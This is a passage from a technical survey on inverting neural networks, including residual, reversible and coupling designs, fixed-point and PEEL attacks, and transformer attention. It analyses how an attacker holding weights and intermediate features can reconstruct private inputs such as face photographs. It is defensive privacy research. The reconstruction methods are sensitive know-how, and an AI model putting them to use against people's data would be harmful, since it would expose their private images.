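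Spectral normalisation does this during training. It estimates the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped), rescaling the vector each time. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. According to Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, each round multiplies the error of the estimate by roughly the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, the program multiplies all the weights by c divided by the estimate. With c = 0.9 and an estimate of 1.8, it halves every weight.

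Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so the true value can slightly exceed c. Behrmann and colleagues therefore computed the singular values exactly after training, and all of them were below 1.

The table gives the percentage of test images that their networks misclassified. All the networks have the same architecture. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and MNIST is a set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

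| Limit c on each layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 6.69 | 23.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 6.78 | 24.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 6.93 | 25.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 8.71 | 29.45 |

At c = 0.9, the limit raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 by 0.09 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in 1,100 images. The other changes to the architecture added a further 1.19 points compared with a conventional 164-layer residual network, which had an error rate of 5.50%. Training time also rose from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per batch of 128 images.

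How much limiting L hurts performance depends on the task. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) describes networks trained to restore degraded images, such as blurred ones. Their results improved as L approached 1, and a larger network beat a smaller one only when L was close to 1. Designers thus have a reason to choose L close to 1, where inversion is slowest and most sensitive to errors.

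### Reconstructing images from trained networks

Behrmann and colleagues ran their trained classifiers backwards with 100 updates per block. With c = 0.9, the recovered CIFAR-10 images matched the originals. Just 5 to 20 updates per block also gave visually perfect images. Reconstructing 100 images with that many updates took 0.15 to 0.75 seconds, about as long as running the network forward 5 to 20 times.

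The theorem predicts roughly this speed. Each block contains three layers, so a limit of 0.9 per layer gives L of at most 0.9³, or 0.73. At that value, 19 updates guarantee an error below 1% of the size of the first step. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 updates were enough in most cases, although the experiments usually used 50 to 100 to be safe.

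When the same architecture was trained without the limit, reconstruction failed completely on CIFAR-10, even after 100 updates per block, but was close to exact on MNIST. Behrmann and colleagues concluded that a network trained without a constraint is unlikely to be invertible, though it may be, and that it is hard to predict which networks will be.

They attribute the CIFAR-10 failure to the weights. In about two thirds of the layers of the unconstrained networks, the largest singular value was well above 1. This makes contraction unlikely but does not exclude it, because three layers that scale by at most 0.8, 1.5 and 0.8 give a product of 0.96. The failed reconstructions are stronger evidence, because a hundred updates would have been enough if every block had been a contraction with L comfortably below 1. At least one block therefore did not meet that condition.

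It is still uncertain whether those CIFAR-10 networks merged different images. Some blocks may have had two solutions, like the example with a = −3, and others a single solution that fixed-point inversion could not reach, like the block 3x. The experiment used only one algorithm, so it cannot distinguish these cases, and an attacker who searches for a matching image by other means might succeed.

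The MNIST result also does not prove that the network is invertible. Fixed-point inversion needs g to contract distances only around the points it visits, and the test images may have kept it in regions where the unconstrained blocks did so. Inversion could still fail on an unusual image. It can also fail on MNIST digits in other networks. Gholami and colleagues passed a digit through a single block with random weights and then solved the corresponding differential equation backwards, and the result looked nothing like the digit.

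These results narrow the claim by Tao and colleagues that a residual network might leak data because its differential equation is reversible. The form x + g(x) does not guarantee that this method can invert a network, since the same architecture was reversible on CIFAR-10 only with the limit on its weights. Their own demonstration easily meets the contraction condition, with L at most 0.01 when measured by the largest pixel difference, so it is weak evidence about trained classifiers whose blocks are not contractions.

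### Lipschitz constants of trained networks

Checking whether a given network satisfies the condition is difficult because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Luo and colleagues explain, so no known method is efficient in general. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which can be far too large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compared this product with a direct search for the sharpest change in the output near given images. For an ordinary 110-layer residual network, the search found a factor of 235, while the product was 23.4 billion. Training on images with strong added noise lowered the local factor to 3.8, but the product was then 132 billion.

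The product also varies widely between networks of the same design. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes a collection of 18-layer residual networks in which a similar layer-by-layer estimate had a spread of about 1.2 million. That estimate rearranges each convolution's weights into a matrix, which does not guarantee an upper bound. Luo and colleagues summarise a theory of how such values arise, in which the random choice of training examples steadily pushes the product upwards during training, although other effects can offset this.

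None of these figures is enough to tell whether a particular network is invertible, because they describe whole networks and the theorem is about blocks. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks, and if each stretched distances by 10.6%, together they would stretch them about 230-fold. Blocks with L = 0.11 could do that, and all of them would be invertible. A low figure doesn't prove invertibility either, because a Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function stretches distances, while recovering the input depends on the smallest. The ReLU has a constant of 1 but maps all negative numbers to 0.

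A network does not always need a large Lipschitz constant to be accurate. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained two small networks without convolutions that both classified 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Because the training methods differed, one network had an upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant and the other had 7,618.8.

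A language model with 145 million parameters lost much more accuracy. With a bound below 10, it predicted 21% of the next pieces of text correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. However, Newhouse and colleagues limited the whole network, which is much stricter than the contraction condition. Fifty-four blocks with L = 0.9 satisfy that condition and could still stretch distances by a factor of up to 10¹⁵. Making each block of a language model a contraction could therefore reduce accuracy less than these results suggest.

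## Networks reversible by design, and how rounding error can defeat them

Limiting every block's Lipschitz constant makes a residual network invertible, but it restricts what the network can learn, and an attacker still needs several passes to invert each block. Reversible networks arrange the same parts so that inversion takes one pass and the learned functions need no constraint. Engineers designed them mainly to save memory, but an attacker who has the weights and the features can use the inverse equally well.

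### Coupling blocks

A coupling block splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and contains two learned functions, f and g. It computes

y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂), then y₂ = x₂ + g(y₁).

The inverse subtracts the same corrections in the opposite order:

x₂ = y₂ − g(y₁), then x₁ = y₁ − f(x₂).

Unlike the correction in an ordinary residual block, each correction in a reversible block depends only on the half of the features that it does not change, so anyone who has the output can recompute it.

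With f(v) = v², g(v) = 2v and the input (2, 3), the block outputs y₁ = 2 + 9 = 11 and y₂ = 3 + 22 = 25. The inverse first recovers x₂ = 25 − 22 = 3, then x₁ = 11 − 9 = 2.

Neither function is a contraction, since g doubles every distance and the slope of v² grows without limit. The function f is not injective, because 3 and −3 both give 9. The input can still be recovered, because the reverse pass computes f(3) again and subtracts it rather than inverting f. An ordinary residual block with the same correction, x + x², is not invertible, because it maps both 0 and −1 to 0.

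### RevNet and i-RevNet

In *The Reversible Residual Network*, Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017) built image classifiers called RevNets from coupling blocks. During training, a RevNet recomputes its features from the output, block by block, so the memory they take does not grow with depth. This makes each training step about 50% slower in practice. On ImageNet, a 104-layer RevNet misclassified 23.10% of images, against 23.01% for a conventional 101-layer network with about as many weights. Sander and colleagues failed to get the same memory saving from the explicit reverse step at that depth.

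Only parts of a RevNet are reversible. The layers that shrink the feature grids discard numbers, so the training program stores their inputs. An attacker who receives the final features can exactly reverse the layers after the last shrinking layer, but does not have that shrinking layer's input.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, closed these gaps by replacing each shrinking layer with the rearrangement into extra channels that Behrmann and colleagues later adopted. In one version, a 224 by 224 photograph becomes 150,528 features at every depth, the same as its number of pixel values. The network loses information only at the end, when it averages each channel's 7-by-7 grid and keeps 3,072 numbers.

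i-RevNet was designed to test the belief, common among researchers, that classifiers succeed by gradually discarding irrelevant detail. It discards nothing before the final average. With 29 million weights, it misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet images, against 25.2% for a RevNet of similar size. A version that adds channels of zeros at the start matched the 24.7% error of a 50-layer residual network, but needed 181 million weights instead of 26 million.

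The inverse network requires no training, since it consists of the same blocks in reverse order, with the corrections subtracted. Anyone with the weights and the features from before the final average can reconstruct the photograph with about as much computation as classifying it, without assuming anything about what photographs look like.

Jacobsen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation images forwards and backwards through their network and found an average error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the image's size. The average error for 10,000 images of random noise was 5 × 10⁻⁶. An error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a PSNR of at least 110 decibels, so rounding each value to the nearest whole intensity level would return the original pixels exactly. The result on noise shows that recovery does not depend on the input resembling the training images.

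The features after the final average are much safer to share. Jacobsen and colleagues compressed them further and found that about 200 numbers per image were enough to tell 100 ImageNet categories apart with little loss of accuracy. A device could send only those numbers, but it would first have to run almost the whole network, which split inference is meant to avoid.

They also compare the design to a Feistel cipher, an encryption scheme that alternates between two halves of a message in the same way and is easy to reverse with the key. In a coupling network the weights serve as the key, so publishing them reveals it.

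### Inverse stability

The inverse formula is exact, but computers round their results. Single precision, the usual format for features, keeps about seven significant digits. If x₁ is 0.1234567 and f(x₂) is 1,000, a computer that keeps seven digits stores their sum as 1,000.123. Subtracting 1,000 then returns 0.123, so the last four digits of x₁ are lost.

Gomez and colleagues found that such errors accumulate over many layers but were too small to affect training. They also point out that storing the features as whole multiples of one small unit avoids the errors, because additions are then exact and subtraction undoes them perfectly. The functions f and g can still use ordinary rounded arithmetic, because both passes compute the same rounded value.

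The less a small error in the features grows when the network runs backwards, the more stable the network's inverse is. In the example above, suppose an attacker has 11.1 instead of 11 for y₁, with y₂ still 25. The reverse pass gives x₂ = 25 − 22.2 = 2.8 instead of 3, and x₁ = 11.1 − 7.84 = 3.26 instead of 2. The error of 0.1 in y₁ has become an error of 1.26 in x₁. The block is exactly invertible, but its inverse is unstable at this input and becomes more unstable as x₂ grows.

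Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, separate two sources of error. Let δ be the rounding error in the features, δ′ the rounding error of the reverse pass, and K the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. The error in the recovered input is then at most

K · ‖δ‖ + ‖δ′‖.

An attacker can make δ′ tiny by computing in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits. They cannot reduce δ, because it arose on the device that computed the features.

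Jacobsen and colleagues measured how i-RevNet responds to small changes in a photograph. Out of 150,528 independent directions of change, 10,000 accounted for 97% of the total squared response. The network therefore shrinks most small changes, and the inverse has to magnify them. The researchers also mixed the features of two photographs and ran the mixture backwards through the network. The images were noisy but mostly recognisable, which suggests that features with sizeable errors can still reveal what a picture shows.

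### Worst-case bounds and measured errors

In the invertible residual networks of Behrmann and colleagues, limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 0.9 keeps a block's constant L at or below about 0.73. By the 1/(1 − L) bound, an error can then grow at most 3.7-fold per block, or about 10²²-fold over 39 blocks. (Their appendix describes 39 blocks for the CIFAR network, but the main text gives 54, which would make the factor about 10³⁰.) Rounding in single precision introduces relative errors of about 10⁻⁷, so the bound would allow an error 10¹⁵ times the size of the image, but the actual reconstructions looked perfect.

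The bound is so loose because it assumes that inverting every block amplifies the same error as much as possible. Inverting a block amplifies an error by 3.7 only if the block's correction cancels 73% of the difference between two inputs, as g(x) = −0.73x does. With g(x) = +0.73x, the block enlarges the difference and the inverse divides the error by 1.73. A trained block probably shrinks differences in some directions and enlarges them in others, and all 39 blocks would have to shrink the same direction for the error to grow by a factor of 10²². The three layers in a block also reach 0.73 together only if the directions they stretch most are aligned.

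A worst-case bound for all possible inputs is a poor guide to how much the inverse magnifies errors near one photograph, because the local magnification can be far lower. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues measured this in an additive coupling network, a different design from the contractive one, which they trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. The smallest factor by which the network stretched a small change in an input was 0.061, so the inverse of the whole network magnified small errors near that input by at most about 16.

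*FloDR* (2026) uses an invertible network to draw two-dimensional maps of complex data, and its round-trip error is small. In single precision, the median error was between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the input's size, and the largest was 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. In double precision, the error stayed below 10⁻¹⁴. However, the network's inverse magnifies some feature values that no training point produces.

### Exploding inverses

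Small errors are not guaranteed, and the type of coupling makes a large difference. The blocks described so far are additive. An affine coupling block also multiplies:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ · s(x₁) + t(x₁),

where s and t are learned functions and s is never zero. The inverse subtracts t(x₁) and divides by s(x₁), so a tiny s makes it magnify errors enormously. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues prove that if the learned functions have finite Lipschitz constants, the inverse of an additive block has one too. No such constant covers every input to an affine block.

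They illustrate the problem with a block that multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. When many such blocks are chained, the result settles near 0.137 whatever the input, because each block shrinks the input's contribution tenfold. After eight blocks, an input of 1 contributes less than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers. The stored number then no longer determines the input, even though the formula still has an inverse.

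The same study tested two published generative models trained on CIFAR-10, Glow and Residual Flow. Both are normalising flows, invertible networks that turn images into random noise and produce new images when run backwards. Glow uses affine coupling, while Residual Flow uses contractive residual blocks. The researchers ran images forwards and then backwards through the models, including 10,000 from each of several collections unlike the training data.

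| Images | Glow: infinite error | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Three kinds of random noise | 100% | none left | 0.0019 to 0.017 |

Residual Flow never produced an infinite error. Its mean error on CIFAR-10 was about 460 times Glow's, perhaps because it inverts each block by fixed-point iteration and stops after finitely many updates. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these models, a mean error of 0.029, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, is about 0.13 of an intensity level on the 0-to-255 scale, which would be invisible.

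Glow's infinite errors also make its inputs look better protected from reconstruction than they are, because one broken pixel makes the whole image's error infinite. In some of the published reconstructions, only parts of the picture are broken.

Glow's good results on CIFAR-10 are probably due in part to its training objective, which penalises shrinking any direction too much. This keeps the inverse stable, but only around the training images. Even there, the researchers searched among variations of a training image smaller than one intensity level and found some that the model reconstructed badly. In theory, a user could defend against reconstruction by altering a photograph imperceptibly before processing it, but the study did not propose or test this.

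Ordinary classifiers have no such term in their training objective. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues trained coupling networks to classify CIFAR-10, with and without a penalty for reacting strongly, in either direction, to small changes:

| Coupling | Penalty | Accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | 89.73% | 0.043 |
| Additive | Yes | 89.71% | 0.0011 |
| Affine | No | 89.07% | Infinite |
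| Affine | Yes | 89.47% | 0.00096 |

Accuracy therefore gives almost no indication of whether a network is reversible in practice. A designer could leave an affine network unstable with little harm, but anyone using reversal to save memory has a reason to add the penalty. The infinite error comes from applying the inverse formula directly, so an attacker might still find the image by searching for one that produces the same features. Additive networks can become unstable too. The researchers' additive networks developed exploding inverses when trained as generators solely against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones.

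Newer models still have this problem. The flow in *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) is exactly invertible in theory but can stop being invertible numerically during training. Adding random noise to the training images and gradually removing it during training made the flow invertible again, provided it ran in double precision. An attacker cannot get double precision from features that a phone has already computed in single precision.

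### Differential equations that do not run backwards

Rounding and step errors affect differential equations in the same way. Gholami and colleagues consider dz/dt = −100z, which shrinks an input of 1 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ by t = 1. Running the equation backwards multiplies the end state, and any error in it, by e¹⁰⁰. They estimate that recovering the input to within 1% takes about 200,000 steps. With plain Euler steps in both directions, the recovered input would be about 5% too small after that many steps, and getting within 1% would take closer to a million.

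For dz/dt = −10,000z, no number of steps is enough in double precision. The end state would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, but the smallest positive number that double precision can store is about 10⁻³²⁴. The computer therefore stores zero for every ordinary input, although in the exact solution different inputs have different end states.

Rounding error can also prevent the recovery of an image. Gholami and colleagues could not recover an MNIST digit from the output of a block with one convolution, a ReLU and random weights. Using a solver that adjusts its own step size did not help, nor did replacing the ReLU with smoother functions. Recovery failed even without a nonlinearity, so the ReLU cannot be the main cause. The equation is then linear, and every linear equation is reversible in theory, so the failure was numerical.

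They attribute it to large weights. For a related equation with 100 features and a random weight matrix, reversal to single-precision accuracy took 10,000 steps. The spectral norm of such a matrix grows with the square root of the number of features, and rescaling the matrix to keep the norm fixed made reversal feasible.

This explains why the result is compatible with the MNIST inversions in the contraction experiments, where even networks trained without a limit returned digits almost exactly. Those networks were trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Behrmann and colleagues also inverted each block with fixed-point iteration instead of following a differential equation backwards. Smaller weights are the most likely reason for the difference, but the published singular values are for CIFAR-10 networks, so they do not settle the question. In any case, how easily an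 image of a digit can be recovered depends on the weights that processed it.

### Solvers with an exact reverse step

Researchers who train neural differential equations want to recompute features backwards for the same reason as RevNet's designers. Blasingame and Liu (2025), in *Rex*, call a step analytically reversible if undoing it requires solving an implicit equation, and algebraically reversible if a formula undoes it. Euler's method is only analytically reversible. Running an explicit Runge–Kutta method, such as Euler's, with a negative step size does not exactly undo its steps.

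The way round this is to carry a second copy of the state, as a coupling block does with its two halves. McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, give a recipe that makes any one-step method reversible. Let Ψₕ(v) be the change that the method makes to v over a step of size h. Starting from two identical copies, y and z, of the input, each step computes

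y′ = λy + (1 − λ)z + Ψₕ(z), then z′ = z − Ψ₋ₕ(y′),

and the reverse step is

z = z′ + Ψ₋ₕ(y′), then y = (y′ − (1 − λ)z − Ψₕ(z)) / λ.

With λ = 1, this is a coupling block. An example is dx/dt = x with one Euler step of size 1 and an input of 1, the case in which the explicit reverse step returned 0. The solver computes y′ = 1 + 1 = 2 and z′ = 1 + 2 = 3. Reversing gives z = 3 − 2 = 1 and y = 2 − 1 = 1, which recovers the input exactly despite the large step.

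An attacker needs both copies. If the device sends only y′ = 2 and the attacker assumes that z′ is also 2, the reverse step gives z = 0 and y = 2. The attacker knows that the two copies started out equal, which gives as many equations as there are missing numbers. Solving them gives z′ = 3 here, but in a real network this would again mean solving an implicit problem.

The second copy also makes these solvers less stable. On equations whose solution should decay to zero, numerical solutions from the earlier asynchronous leapfrog and reversible Heun methods do not decay at any step size. McCallum and Foster fix this by choosing λ slightly below 1, typically 0.99 to 0.999. The reverse step then divides by λ, so even if the network does not amplify it, an error in y grows about 2.7-fold over 100 steps at λ = 0.99 and about 23,000-fold over 1,000.

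Blasingame and Liu adapted the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and report reconstruction close to machine precision. Their solver also handles stochastic equations, which add random noise at every step. Reversing these exactly requires the same random numbers as the forward run, so the solver does not help an attacker who never sees the noise. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that repeat one layer until its output settles.

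Other work gives up exactness to regain stability. *Explicit and Effectively Symmetric Runge-Kutta Methods* (2025) introduced solvers that need no second copy and are almost reversible. For the simplest of these, Shmelev, Thompson and Salvi (2025), in *Explicit and Effectively Symmetric Schemes for Neural SDEs on Lie Groups*, show that one step on dx/dt = ax multiplies x by 1 + ρ + ρ²/2 + ρ³/8, where ρ is a times the step size. The step back multiplies by the same expression with −ρ, so the two steps together return 1 − ρ⁶/64 of the input. At ρ = 1 this is 98.4%, whereas Euler's method returned nothing. Halving the step size divides the loss per step by 64, compared with 4 for Euler's method.

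Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026), in *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, compared exactly reversible and almost-reversible solvers on an image generator. They ran 100 photographs back to noise, then regenerated them from the same captions. Increasing guidance, a setting that makes the model follow the caption more closely, raised the error of the almost-reversible solvers but had little effect on the exactly reversible ones.

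The ranking of the solvers changed when the researchers replaced the caption with an unrelated one, which sends the computation along a new path. The almost-reversible solvers scored 23.6 to 23.7 on how well the image matched the new caption, and the exactly reversible ones scored 11.5 to 22.8. Recovering an input is closer to the regeneration test, where exact reversibility has the advantage, because the attacker retraces the original path with the original weights.

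## Recovering inputs from ordinary networks when the weights are known

Most networks in use are neither contractive nor reversible by design, so an attacker has no inverse formula and no guarantee that fixed-point inversion will converge. An attacker who has the weights can still search for an input that produces the features they hold, by running the network forwards on guesses and comparing the results with those features.

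### Searching for an image whose features match

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, gave this search the form that later work builds on. Write Φ(x) for the features of an image x and Φ₀ for the features the attacker holds. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + a · S(x) + b · V(x).

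The fraction measures how badly the features match. The other two terms penalise images that do not look like photographs, and the numbers a and b set how much they count. S(x) adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from their mean. Doubling a value makes it cost 64 times as much, which keeps pixels within a normal range. V(x) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

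V(x) = Σ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)².

This term squares the difference between neighbouring pixels, so a single jump of 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while ten steps of 1 add only 10. It therefore favours gradual changes and softens edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried summing the absolute differences, which keeps edges sharper but left bright spikes in the reconstruction for networks with pooling.

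They inverted each of the 20 layers of a close copy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier without skip connections, for 100 ImageNet photographs. Inverting the convolutional layers produced faithful photographs, which were blurrier for deeper layers. Inverting the fully connected layers near the end produced similar parts in a different arrangement. For example, one flamingo became several, at different positions and sizes. From the 1,000 numbers of the last layer, the search produced five different pictures for one photograph, all practically equivalent to the network.

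The feature error does not reflect this decline. It averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between two images' features at the last layer, the lowest figure for any layer, although reconstructions from that layer were among the least like the originals. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the smoothness term, the features still matched very well, but the images barely resembled photographs. They also made that term a hundred times stronger for the last layers than for the first. Much of what appears in a reconstruction from a deep layer therefore comes from assumptions about what photographs look like.

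Later researchers strengthened those assumptions. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes blurring the image during the search and getting sharper results by shifting it at random. Others trained a second network to turn features into images. With this method, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

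The search works less well from deeper layers for two reasons. Deep features can hold less information. This network reduces 154,587 pixel values to 1,000 numbers, and no algorithm can reverse that without guessing. The search also gets harder, because the gradient has to pass through more nonlinear layers and can lead to a poor match. Only the loss of information protects the input, because a better method may get around a difficult search. Arif and colleagues found a clear case of the search failing for the second reason in an untrained 18-layer residual network. Image search from the last group of blocks gave a very poor picture, but their own method recovered the image well from the same depth, so the information was still there.

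### Solving for one block's input

Their method, PEEL, replaces the single long search with a short problem for each block, starting from the last. It treats a block as

y = Wₛx + W₂ · ReLU(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are convolutions. Wₛ is the skip connection, which either leaves x unchanged or applies a convolution that shrinks the grid.

The ReLU is the only part that is not linear, and PEEL removes it with a simple identity. Any number equals its positive part minus its negative part: 3 = 3 − 0 and −2 = 0 − 2. Doing this to every entry of W₁x gives

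W₁x = p − n, with p = ReLU(W₁x) and n = ReLU(−W₁x).

Neither p nor n has a negative entry. At every position at least one of the two is zero, so their non-zero entries never overlap and the sum of their products, nᵀp, is zero. The block's output becomes y = Wₛx + W₂p, which contains no ReLU. The attacker looks for the x, p and n that minimise

‖y − Wₛx − W₂p‖², subject to W₁x = p − n, p ≥ 0, n ≥ 0 and nᵀp = 0.

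PEEL does not require the correction to be a contraction. For example, the block x + 2 · max(0, x) outputs 3 when its input is 1. Fixed-point inversion starting from 3 alternates forever between −3 and 3. PEEL instead solves x + 2p = 3 and x = p − n. If p is positive, n must be zero, so x = p = 1. If p is zero, the first equation gives x = 3, but the second makes x zero or negative. The only solution is therefore the true input, x = 1.

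However, the equations are not enough to identify the original input when a block maps different inputs to the same output. In the earlier example, x − 3 · max(0, x), the inputs 1 and −2 both satisfy every constraint, and which one PEEL returns depends on where its solver starts.

A general-purpose solver can enforce the constraints, but it took about 30 minutes for a small block with 5 channels of 8 by 8 features. Arif and colleagues therefore turned the constraints into penalties, which cut the time to 40 to 45 seconds. The quantity to minimise is then

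‖y − Wₛx − W₂p‖² + λ₁(nᵀp)² + λ₂‖W₁x − p + n‖².

The paper prints the last term as W₁x − p − n, which contradicts its own constraint. If an entry of W₁x is −2, the correct values are p = 0 and n = 2. The term above is then zero, but the printed one is −4, and no permitted p and n make it zero. This is probably a misprint, because a solver that used it could not have reproduced the features of untrained networks as accurately as PEEL did.

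The solver takes 2,000 gradient steps per block, with λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1,000, and resets any negative entries of p and n to zero after each step. The x it finds becomes the y of the preceding block. Undoing the first block gives the attacker an estimate of the features from the network's opening layers. Those layers often include pooling, which has no inverse, so PEEL finishes with the image search of Mahendran and Vedaldi, which works well at such a shallow depth. On a 152-layer face recogniser, the whole attack took 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

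In an untrained 18-layer network without pooling, a favourable case, the residual blocks could be inverted almost exactly. The relative error in the recovered features of one face was between 0.00004 and 0.00009 in all four groups of blocks. The error of the final image search was 0.02, hundreds of times larger.

### Faces from trained and untrained networks

The main test used 60 photographs, 30 of each of two people, from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Arif and colleagues ran PEEL on the 152-layer face recogniser with random or trained weights, and with or without pooling in the opening layers. The table gives the mean MSE, with the mean PSNR in brackets.

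| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PEEL, random weights, no pooling | 774 (20.1) | 403 (23.2) |
| PEEL, random weights, pooling | 1,917 (15.8) | 1,071 (18.6) |
| PEEL, trained weights, no pooling | 3,790 (12.6) | 2,604 (14.3) |
| PEEL, trained weights, pooling | 5,770 (10.7) | 4,152 (12.2) |
| Generative baseline | 10,493 (8.3) | 10,150 (8.2) |
| Image search alone | 18,220 (5.5) | 10,535 (7.9) |

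The paper claims an order-of-magnitude improvement over the generative baseline. This holds for networks with random weights and no pooling, where the error is 14 and 25 times smaller, but nobody deploys such networks. With trained weights and pooling, the most realistic case, the error is only 1.8 and 2.4 times smaller.

The baseline also has a different aim. It uses an image generator to produce likenesses of a person in the training set, rather than to recover a particular photograph. The comparison uses the likeness closest to each photograph, but a good portrait in another pose would still score badly, so beating this method on pixel error is weak evidence for PEEL. Image search is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of features and has the same goal. PEEL's error is about three times smaller than image search's in the most realistic case. For the first person, image search's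 average error was larger than a plain grey rectangle could produce.

An MSE of 5,770 means a typical error of 76 intensity levels out of 255, which sounds hopeless. However, Arif and colleagues report that images recovered through trained weights tend to come out too dark, and a darkened face can score badly while remaining recognisable. They therefore also tested whether a face recogniser would identify the person, using 100 different people:

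- With random weights, it identified everyone.
- With trained weights, it identified 80.8% when the attacked network itself was the judge, but only 19.2% when a different recogniser judged.
- The generative baseline scored 92.9%.

The 19.2% is far above guessing, so trained networks do leak some information about identity, though much less than the headline result suggests. The baseline scores higher, but the attacker chooses which person it reproduces, so its score shows that the likeness is good, not that the attack has discovered who was in a photograph.

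The researchers suggest two reasons why networks with trained weights are harder to invert. Large weights produce large values of p and n, and the fixed penalty on their product may push the solver towards smaller values and so darker images. Trained layers may also be badly conditioned, meaning they stretch some directions far more than others, which makes their inverse unstable. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because an attacker could choose a better penalty but could not change how well conditioned the layers are.

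The same caution applies to PEEL's apparent robustness to depth. Reconstructions stayed good from 18 to 152 layers, but those networks had random weights, and the deeper ones used a simplified block with two convolutions. The method also assumes blocks without a ReLU after the addition, whereas the original design of He and colleagues has one.

### Networks without skip connections

PEEL failed on VGG, AlexNet and an all-convolutional network, none of which has skip connections. Arif and colleagues explain that a skip connection makes the output nearly linear in the input, while a plain stack of ReLU layers obscures the input.

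A ReLU erases negative values, so a plain ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to be injective, as with the random layers discussed earlier. With fewer outputs, infinitely many inputs can produce exactly the same features. PEEL picks one of these inputs and uses it as the target output for the previous layer, which might be unable to produce it. The next step then starts from a wrong target.

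A residual block can manage without the extra outputs. The skip connection therefore helps, but near-linearity is not the main reason. One of the paper's experiments is consistent with this: residual networks gave comparable reconstructions when the ReLU was replaced with a PReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a learned slope instead of erasing them. A more telling experiment would put PReLUs into a network without skip connections. If PEEL then succeeded, the erased entries would explain its failure with ReLUs in such networks.

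The comparison between architectures cannot show whether skip connections explain PEEL's success on residual networks, because the networks on which it failed differ in other ways too. AlexNet and VGG, for instance, apply max pooling several times, and PEEL would have to estimate the discarded values each time. A cleaner test would remove only the skip connections from a residual network.

PEEL's failure does not make these networks safe, because an image can leak without the skip connections that make block-by-block inversion possible. Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered faithful photographs from every convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type network. They searched for an input that reproduced the features, working through all the layers at once, and favored photograph-like images to help choose among the many inputs that fit.

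### Why the contraction guarantee does not cover transformers

Transformers, the usual design for language models, are also residual networks. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector. Each block then adds two corrections to these vectors, one from self-attention and one from a small fully connected network. Researchers usually call the resulting features hidden states.

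Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, after some linear maps. The weights depend on dot products between vectors, so tokens whose vectors align influence each other more. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Their argument uses single numbers in place of vectors. Take three tokens with the values t, s and −s, and let the weights for the first token be proportional to exp(t · t), exp(t · s) and exp(−t · s). At t = 0 all three weights are equal, and the average is 0. As t moves away from 0, the weights shift towards s or −s, and the average initially changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is the variance of the three values plus 1/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s has no upper limit, neither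 does the rate, so multiplying the correction by a fixed small number cannot make it a contraction everywhere.

The proof relies on unbounded inputs. If the vectors stay within a fixed range, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the range. Most language models rescale each vector before attention, which keeps it within such a range, but ordinary training does not force the constant below 1. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that compares tokens by distance, has a finite constant on all inputs and can be used in an invertible transformer. Standard language models use the dot product instead, so the contraction theorem does not guarantee that fixed-point inversion will work on them.

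### Why different prompts leave different states

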